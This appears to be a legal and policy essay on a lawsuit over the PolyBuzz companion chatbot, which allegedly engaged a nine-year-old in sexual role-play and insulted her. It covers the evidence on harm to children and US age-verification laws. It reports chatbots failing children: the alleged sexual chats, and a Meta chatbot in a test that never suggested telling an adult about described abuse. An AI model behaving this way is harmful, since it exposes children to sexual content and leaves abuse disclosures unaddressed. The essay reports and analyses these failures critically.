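Common Sense Media and Stanford's Brainstorm Lab tested chatbots using accounts modeled on teenagers. In *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, Torney (2025) told a Senate subcommittee about a test in which the user, posing as a 14-year-old, described sexual contact with a teacher. Meta's chatbot kept asking questions and never suggested telling an adult. Torney reports that chatbots responded properly in about one in five conversations about suicide and self-harm, but he gives no rate for sexual content. His organization wants stricter laws, as do the people who wrote the Character.AI report.

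Regulators have published less test data than their warnings suggest. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, cautions that some companion apps allow explicit conversations and let users pick characters such as "the naughty classmate". This closely resembles Connelly's allegations, but the advisory contains no test results. In October 2025 eSafety ordered chatbot companies to explain how they reduce risks to children, with penalties of up to A$825,000 a day for refusing, according to *The Rise of AI Companions*, a policy brief from SickKids, a Toronto children's hospital. The regulator could get better evidence than any outside tester, because the companies hold the logs and could count how often a user who gives a child's age receives a sexual reply.

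Testers looking for failures can choose a suggestive character and steer the chat toward sex, which a nine-year-old might never do. This tends to make the apps look worse than they are in ordinary use. But most tests are short, and Torney says safeguards weaken as conversations get longer. The chats in the complaint reportedly went on for days.

A better test would draw characters at random from several apps and run the same script hundreds of times with each, giving an adult's age in some runs and a child's in others. Comparing the results would show whether the stated age changes the characters' responses. Adults could run this test without involving a child. PolyBuzz would be an obvious app to include, since companies selling parental controls have tested it only informally.

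### What the messages may do to a child

The direct research is about AI use in general, not sexual chatbots. Among the children Common Sense Media surveyed, 54% of daily users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used AI less than once a month or never. Daily users rated their happiness 7.9 out of 10 on average, while children who never used AI rated theirs 8.5. Common Sense Media warns that one survey can't show whether AI makes children lonely or lonely children turn to AI.

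JED's researchers found that students who used AI when distressed reported worse mental health and more suicidal thoughts. Their psychologist, Kayla Anderson, also warns that this doesn't establish cause and effect. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist who was not involved in the research, told NPR that preliminary data from other studies suggest that AI use and mental health affect each other.

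These results are almost irrelevant to Connelly's daughter. Nobody has suggested that she was looking for comfort, and a survey that counts homework help as AI use can't show the effects of sexual role-play.

A young child may be more vulnerable than an adult. SickKids cites research that found children are less likely to challenge answers or sort out misunderstandings with a chatbot than with a person. Firmino says children are also more likely than adults to treat chatbots as human. So a nine-year-old may not be able to dismiss an insult from a chatbot playing a classmate as machine-generated text, even with a notice on the screen. This makes injury more plausible but isn't a measurement of it.

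#### The comparison with pornography

Researchers have studied children's exposure to sexual pictures for decades. *The Exposure of Youth to Unwanted Sexual Material on the Internet* (Mitchell, Finkelhor and Wolak, 2003) reports on a national survey of Americans aged 10 to 17. A quarter had come across sexual pictures online in the previous year without wanting to. Most of them had no negative reaction, but about one in four said they were very or extremely upset.

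*Adolescents and Pornography* (Peter and Valkenburg, 2016) reviewed 20 years of research and found that teenagers who used pornography tended to have more permissive attitudes to sex and more stereotyped beliefs about men and women. Most of the studies had questioned teenagers only once, so they couldn't establish whether the pornography use or the views came first.

The companies can cite this research to argue that most children cope with accidentally seeing images far more graphic than text. Connelly's experts can answer that the character allegedly replied to her daughter, gave her a part in the scene and insulted her, which a picture can't do. The girl was also younger than anyone in the 2003 survey. I think the comparison is more useful for showing how much children's reactions vary than for predicting hers.

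#### The comparison with grooming

An adult grooms a child by winning the child's trust in order to abuse them sexually. Online, grooming can happen entirely through messages. *Everyone Deserves To Be Happy and Safe* (2017), a small British study by Hamilton-Giachritsis and colleagues, found that sexual abuse through technology could affect young people as badly as abuse in person. This weakens any argument that text on a screen can't do serious harm.

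The conversations in the complaint resemble grooming in some ways. The girl was alone with a character that posed as someone her own age, gave her constant attention and made the talk sexual. If some of the harm comes from taking part in something she didn't understand and later felt ashamed of, that harm may be similar whether a person or a chatbot wrote the messages.

But a human abuser deceives the child for his own ends, and much of a victim's distress can come from that betrayal. He may also threaten her, demand pictures, share them or try to meet her. No report suggests that the chatbot did any of this. A child who learns that the classmate was only software might be relieved, or she might be more confused or feel foolish for believing in him. Nobody seems to have studied which reaction is more common.

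The Australian regulator also suggests that sexualized chats could leave a child less able to recognize unsafe behavior, and so easier for a real abuser to groom. This is plausible, but the advisory cites no study for it. Even if it is right, a court can't award much in damages for the risk of abuse that hasn't happened.

#### Doubts and benefits

Some researchers think the public exaggerates the harm that technology does to young people. Orben and Przybylski, in *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019), analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the differences in their well-being. This is a good reason to distrust claims that chatbots seriously harm most young people, but not to doubt that one child was injured, because an average over so many teenagers can hide severe harm to a few.

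Companion apps also seem to help some people. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, by De Freitas and colleagues, found that talking to one eased adults' loneliness about as much as talking to another person. In a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, Maples and colleagues (2024) found that 3% said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts, although the study had no comparison group. Robb reports that almost two in five teenagers who used companions told Common Sense Media they had applied social skills in real life after practicing them with a chatbot.

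Cloud Whale could use these findings when a jury weighs the risks of PolyBuzz's design against its benefits. They support keeping companion apps available to adults and perhaps offering some version to teenagers. I can't see how they support sexual role-play with a nine-year-old, and no researcher seems to claim any benefit from that.

### The missing study

Researchers would need to follow a large group of children, including many under 13, from before they first used a companion app. They would measure each child's mental health at intervals and use chat logs to identify the children who received sexual messages. Then they would compare those children with others of similar age, family background and earlier health.

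The most reliable way to test whether sexual chatbots harm children would be to assign children at random to receive sexual messages, but no ethics board would approve such a study.

Even observational studies are difficult. A researcher who saw sexual messages arriving on a child's phone would have to stop them, which would end the exposure the study was meant to measure. Parents would need to consent, and those who let a university read their child's chats would probably supervise the child more closely than most parents do. Asking children afterward avoids some of these problems, but questions about sex can upset young children or introduce ideas they didn't have. The companies would also have to hand over logs that could be used against them in court.

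Researchers might avoid some of these problems by studying the effects of a ban. Robb notes that Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat in November 2025. Researchers could compare young users' mental health before and after the ban with that of children who had never used the app. But they couldn't separate the effect of ending sexual chats from that of losing a favorite companion, and probably few of the users were nine.

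### Proving injury in one child

To prove causation, Connelly has to show both that sexual chats with a machine can cause the kind of injury her daughter has and that they caused her daughter's injury. The missing study would mainly help with the first part, but it could also help with the second.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 nine-year-olds need therapy for anxiety in a given year, and that 25 of every 100 otherwise similar children who had sexual chats need it. Then 15 of those 25 would not have needed therapy without the chats, so the chance that any one of them needed it because of the chats is 15/25, or 60%, which is enough for "more likely than not". If 15 rather than 25 of the children who had the chats needed therapy, the chance would be 5/15, or 33%, and the statistics alone would favor the companies. Nobody knows the real numbers, so Connelly will have to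 rely on evidence about her daughter.

California courts don't require statistics on this kind of harm, and an expert can reason from a child's history. But under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), the judge must exclude speculative expert opinion. The companies will probably argue that any opinion about chatbots and children is speculation because nobody has studied the question. Connelly's lawyers should reply that their expert relies on decades of work with children who have had sexual experiences too early, and that the chatbot is only a new way for that to happen.

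#### The change in her behavior

Barmann writes that Connelly told NBC Bay Area her daughter was "playing dolls" before the chats, and that "now she's just a little bit different". A mother is well placed to notice such a change, but a child can lose interest in dolls around nine for other reasons. The companies could also quote "a little bit" to argue that the distress was not serious.

Connelly's account of the change is stronger evidence if she noticed it before she found the logs, because what she read could not have influenced her observation. If she found the logs first, she might have reinterpreted ordinary moodiness as damage, as any horrified parent could. A teacher who noticed something at the time and knew nothing about PolyBuzz would be a better witness on this point than anyone in the family.

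The dates in the logs would also help show whether the chats harmed the girl. A sudden change in the week of the chats would be stronger evidence that they did than a gradual change that had begun months earlier. But something else might have happened that week, such as trouble with a friend, a move or another upsetting video. Adults could also have hurt her after finding the chats, by getting angry or questioning her repeatedly. Connelly could argue that the chats caused this distress too, because nobody would have questioned her daughter without them.

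A problem the child already had would not necessarily defeat the claim. In California, a defendant is responsible for making an existing condition worse, and can't avoid liability by showing that a tougher child would have coped. But it would be hard to separate the new harm from the old.

#### What a therapist can say

The girl's therapist can describe her symptoms, her progress and what she has said about the chats. This is probably the family's most persuasive testimony, but a therapist's job is to help the child rather than investigate other explanations for her symptoms. The California Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *People v. Bledsoe* (1984), when it barred prosecutors from using "rape trauma syndrome" to prove that a rape had occurred. It noted that counselors are trained not to judge whether their clients are telling the truth.

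Connelly has an advantage over many families in abuse cases, because the logs should prove what was written to her daughter. The therapist doesn't have to establish what happened, but the lawyers still have to show how it affected the girl, and they would benefit from hiring a psychologist who has never treated her. This expert would read the school, medical and therapy records, interview the family, test the girl with standard questionnaires and consider each alternative cause of any harm. The companies can ask to have their own expert examine her.

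*Impact of Sexual Abuse on Children* (Kendall-Tackett, Williams and Finkelhor, 1993) reviewed 45 studies of sexually abused children. No single symptom appeared in a majority of the children, and about a third had no symptoms. Neither expert should therefore treat nightmares or sexualized behavior as proof that a chatbot harmed the girl, or the absence of such symptoms as proof that she was unharmed.

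If the records support it, a careful expert for the family could say that the chats were the kind of experience that can distress a young child, that her symptoms began soon afterward, and that no other cause explains them as well. The expert could then conclude that the chats were probably a substantial factor in causing her symptoms. Because studies are lacking, the family's expert could not justifiably say that research has proved sexual chatbots traumatize children, nor could the companies' expert justifiably say that they are harmless.

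The girl's future would be the least certain part of either opinion, and it affects how much a jury might award. About two-thirds of the children in the 1993 review showed recovery within 12 to 18 months, but those children had been abused by people rather than a chatbot. A trial is probably more than a year away, and by then the girl's school reports and therapy notes should be a better guide than any expert's forecast today.

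## Who should check a child's age

Nobody argues that a nine-year-old should be using a sexual chatbot, but there is disagreement over who should have to check a user's age. Meta wants app stores to do it, while Apple and Google, which run the stores, want app developers to do most of it. Some trade groups would rely on parents. Civil liberties groups think the law shouldn't force anyone to check, because identifying children requires checking adults' ages too.

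### Four answers

Meta says the app store is the obvious place to check a child's age because nearly every download passes through it. A parent would deal with the check once instead of for dozens of apps, and fewer companies would hold copies of identity documents. Meta also has its own reason to favor this approach, since Instagram might otherwise have to check ages itself. The Digital Childhood Alliance, a coalition of child-safety groups, campaigns for laws that put this duty on app stores, and Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Meta was helping to fund it. Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, defends his state's app store law as a matter of parents' rights. "Parents deserve to know what their children are downloading," he wrote in a statement quoted by The Texas Tribune.

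Apple made the opposite case in *Helping Protect Kids Online*, a paper it published in February 2025. It compared an app store to a shopping mall where one shop sells alcohol, and argued that the shop should check ages rather than the mall checking everyone at the entrance. Google made a similar proposal the next month, under which stores would pass a child's age range to the apps that need it and developers would decide what to do with it. This approach suits PolyBuzz in one respect, because a sexual chatbot is clearly the kind of app that should check ages. But it relies on the app to do so, and reviewers found that PolyBuzz's app accepted whatever birth date they typed.

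Many consumer and child-safety groups also want to hold the app's maker responsible, for a different reason. The Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model law that more than 70 organizations endorse, treats chatbots as products whose makers are liable for injuries, "just like a charger that starts a fire". A company that expected to pay for such injuries would have a financial reason to check ages, even if no law specified how.

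Trade groups such as NetChoice, whose members include Google and Meta, often argue in court that parents can already use the controls on a child's phone. Parents know their child, and families differ on what they allow a 15-year-old to do. But parents can't forbid an app they have never heard of, unless the phone requires their approval for every download.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the American Civil Liberties Union oppose mandatory age checks, as do some of the companies' allies. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said that people should not have to show ID for information online "any more than they would to enter a bookstore" (CCIA, 2026). Some adults have no ID, and others want to read about abuse or sexuality without giving their names. Biometric Update's *App store age verification law back on in Texas* reported that a student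 group that sued over the Texas law argues that young people have rights here too.

This objection is strong for most apps but weaker for PolyBuzz, which already claims to exclude minors. Even so, a leaked list of people who had proved their age to use an erotic chatbot would be unusually damaging.

### How the methods work and fail

A stated birth date is the cheapest method and reveals little about the user, but it works only on children who tell the truth.

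Software can check an identity document by reading the birth date from a photograph of it and looking for signs of forgery. Better systems also require a live selfie and compare it with the picture on the document, so that a child can't use her mother's driver's license. This is probably the hardest method for a nine-year-old to beat, but it also collects the most sensitive data. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained about 70,000 users' ID photographs from a contractor that handled disputes about age.

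Face-based age estimation uses a program trained on photographs of people of known age to estimate how old someone on camera is, without needing their name. The best public tests come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, which published results for six programs in 2024. On a set of visa photographs, the average error was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 in its 2014 tests. Errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's. Newer programs are probably more accurate.

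With errors of that size, software can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. Companies therefore often set a higher threshold, such as 25, and ask anyone who looks younger to prove their age in another way. This catches more teenagers but also makes many people in their early twenties show ID. A nine-year-old is a much easier case, because the software would have to mistake her for someone twice her age. She would be more likely to get through by pointing the camera at an older face. In July 2025 some British users got past Discord's face check with images of a video game character, and NIST's error rates don't cover this kind of trick.

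Companies can also infer age from behavior, such as what a person searches for, which videos they watch and how long they have had the account. The user doesn't have to do anything, but the company has to analyze everyone's activity, and it may classify a father as a child because he plays cartoons for his children. No independent test of the error rate seems to exist. On a shared phone, the software would probably detect an adult, since most of the activity would be the mother's.

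The phone or app store sends an app an age signal, which gives the user's age group based on the birth date a parent entered when setting up the phone. The app receives only the group, such as "under 13", which is good for privacy. But the signal is only as accurate as the date the parent entered, and it describes the account or device, regardless of who is using it.

### *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*

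The Supreme Court's main decision on compulsory age checks online is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which a trade group for the pornography industry challenged a 2023 Texas law. The law requires a commercial website to verify that its visitors are at least 18 if more than a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors. Visitors can prove their age with government ID or transaction records, such as those for a mortgage.

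The justices disagreed mainly about how strictly a court should review the law. Few laws pass strict scrutiny, which requires a state to have a compelling aim and to choose the means that restrict speech least. Intermediate scrutiny requires only that the law advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for six justices, applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law. He reasoned that a state may keep this material from minors, who have no right to it, and that asking for proof of age is an ordinary way to do so. He considered the burden on adults incidental. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, argued that adults have a right to the material and that Texas was burdening their access to it because of its content, which normally calls for strict scrutiny.

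Thomas's reasoning depends on the material being obscene for minors. It could probably support a law that requires proof of age for sexual chatbots, although it is unclear how anyone would measure whether a third of an app's content is obscene for minors when the app writes its text on request. The reasoning offers much less support for checking ages across a whole app store, where most apps are lawful for children.

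The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, took a different approach to the state's app store law in June 2026. It applied intermediate scrutiny because it saw app listings as proposals for commercial transactions, and the First Amendment gives commercial speech less protection. The judges reasoned that even free apps involve a transaction, since users give their data in exchange.

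In *Fifth Circuit Keeps Doing Fifth Circuit Things*, Goldman (2026) objects that schools, churches and governments give apps away, and that many apps collect no private data. He adds that the court cited *Free Speech Coalition* only twice and ignored that the ruling was limited to material that is obscene for minors. Goldman opposes all compulsory age checks, but his criticism seems right, because by the court's logic a free news site that collects its readers' data would also be commercial speech.

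### The app store laws

Texas's Senate Bill 2420 requires app stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before anyone under 18 downloads an app or makes an in-app purchase. Developers must say which of four age groups their apps suit: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adults. The law was due to start on January 1, 2026, but Judge Robert Pitman blocked it about a week earlier, according to *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect* (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026). He compared it to making every bookstore check every customer's age at the door. He also found that Texas had not chosen the least restrictive means and that the law overlooked apps already installed on a phone, according to National Law Review.

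The Fifth Circuit lifted Pitman's order in late May, and the Supreme Court declined to restore it on July 6. Swift (2026) reports in *US appeals court mulls constitutionality of Texas app store law* that the appeals judges discussed whether an app store is more like a bookstore or a shopping mall at an August 4 hearing, and seemed to be considering whether to send the case back to Pitman. No final ruling seems to have followed, so Texas can enforce the law for now. Goldman notes that Google and Apple did not challenge the law themselves and complied as soon as the Fifth Circuit acted.

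Another Texas case could affect what states may require of the apps. In July a Fifth Circuit panel held that Section 230 overrides a state requirement to monitor and filter what minors see, according to Mealey's *Split 5th Circuit Affirms One Injunction, Vacates Another* (2026). The full court threw out that opinion in October and will rehear the case.

Utah passed the first app store law in March 2025, with duties much like those in Texas. As passed, it also lets families sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The legislature originally set the main duties to begin in May 2026, but Cobler and Nguyen wrote in July that the law had not yet taken effect. No court seems to have ruled on it. On October 28, Schruers's association sued over a similar Alabama law.

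California's AB 1043 is much milder. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027 (Alajaji, 2026, *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect*), and no court seems to have blocked it. The company behind a device's operating system (Google, for most Android phones) must ask whoever sets up the device for the user's age or birth date. Developers must request the user's age group when someone downloads and opens their app. Nobody has to show ID, and parents don't have to approve anything. For devices set up before 2027, operating system companies have until July 2027 to offer the same question.

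Google and Meta supported AB 1043, which requires less of app stores than Texas's law does but still lets apps learn a child's age group. The EFF opposed it. *A.B. 1043’s Internet Age Gates Hurt Everyone* (Tsukayama, 2026) argues that California can make the internet safer without sacrificing free speech and privacy. *California Steps Back From Dangerous Expansion of its Age-Gating Law* (Alajaji, 2026) reports that legislators considered widening the law this year but removed the provisions that worried the EFF most.

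Under AB 1043, a developer that receives an age signal counts as knowing the user's age group. This would largely settle the dispute over what Cloud Whale "knows" for future users. But the signals begin on the day SB 243's duties to known minors apparently end. Only the attorney general can enforce AB 1043, so a family could not sue under it.

### Google and the state chatbot bills

State chatbot laws also affect how much an app must find out about its users. Eleven states had such laws by June 2026, according to *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). In March, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All six bills resembled a new Oregon law but were less strict with companies.

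Five of the bills exempted chatbots inside another service, which could have spared Google and Meta. The bills also limited lawsuits, and the strictest left enforcement entirely to the state's attorney general. The bills carefully defined when a company had to treat someone as a child. Arizona's extra rules covered only "an account holder who is a minor", so they would not have protected a child who used a chatbot without an account.

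Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the Hawaii text at a hearing. It did not respond when Transformer asked about the exemptions and its part in shaping the bills. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that counts Google as a member, said he had not seen a model bill but that Google was "consistent on what they want to see" when it discussed individual provisions. His own objection was to the Hawaii bill's wording on age, which he thought could push companies to verify everyone's age or collect too much data.

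The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said lobbyists commonly supply whole bills and use other groups to create an appearance of local support. The shared wording suggests coordination but doesn't establish that Google wrote the text.

The exemption for built-in chatbots would not help Cloud Whale, because PolyBuzz is a separate app. The limits on lawsuits would help the company, because Connelly could not have brought her claim under SB 243 if California had left enforcement to its attorney general.

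### Where each law would have stopped her

AB 1043 takes effect too late to govern Connelly's case, and the Texas and Utah laws protect people in those states. The events Barmann describes are still a useful test of all three laws.

None of the three would have kept the advertisement off her screen, because they regulate stores, devices and apps rather than YouTube's choice of ads.

Suppose the girl had her own phone and a child's Google account. Texas's law would have blocked the download unless her mother agreed, and a mother who saw the app's adult rating would most likely refuse. Utah's law would work the same way once in force. In California, under AB 1043, the girl could still have installed PolyBuzz. The app would have received a signal that she was under 13 when she opened it, but this would have prevented her first message only if Cloud Whale had enforced its own ban.

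All three laws would probably have failed because the girl was using her mother's phone and account. The store would have checked the mother's age, and AB 1043's signal describes the child who mainly uses a device, so it would have missed a girl who borrowed one. A selfie check inside the app would have had a better chance of working because it examines whoever is holding the phone, but none of these laws requires one.

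If the law left age checks to parents, the girl's access to the chatbot would have depended on Connelly's settings in Google's store and on the phone. With no compulsory checks, only those settings and Cloud Whale's voluntary measures could have kept her from it. An opponent of age checks could argue that a lawsuit like Connelly's is a better remedy, because it makes the careless company pay without requiring other people to show ID. That is a reasonable position for adults, but a lawsuit helps a child only after the injury, unless the threat of one makes companies more careful.

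If the app store had refused her, the girl could still have used PolyBuzz in a browser. The Texas and Utah app store laws don't cover that, and under AB 1043, ordinary websites don't receive age signals. If PolyBuzz's app had already received her age signal, Cloud Whale would count as knowing her age group on the website too, but it would have to recognize her as the same user.

A law like the one in *Free Speech Coalition* could make PolyBuzz's website demand proof of age if enough of its content counted as sexual material harmful to minors. California's Adam's Law applies however much of the content is sexual. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, write that it requires companies to determine every user's age or protect everyone as a minor. This requirement should cover PolyBuzz's website as well as its app from July 2027. How well it works will depend on what counts as determining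 a user's age. If a company can rely on the phone's age signal or on the account, a nine-year-old who borrows her mother's phone could still pass for an adult.
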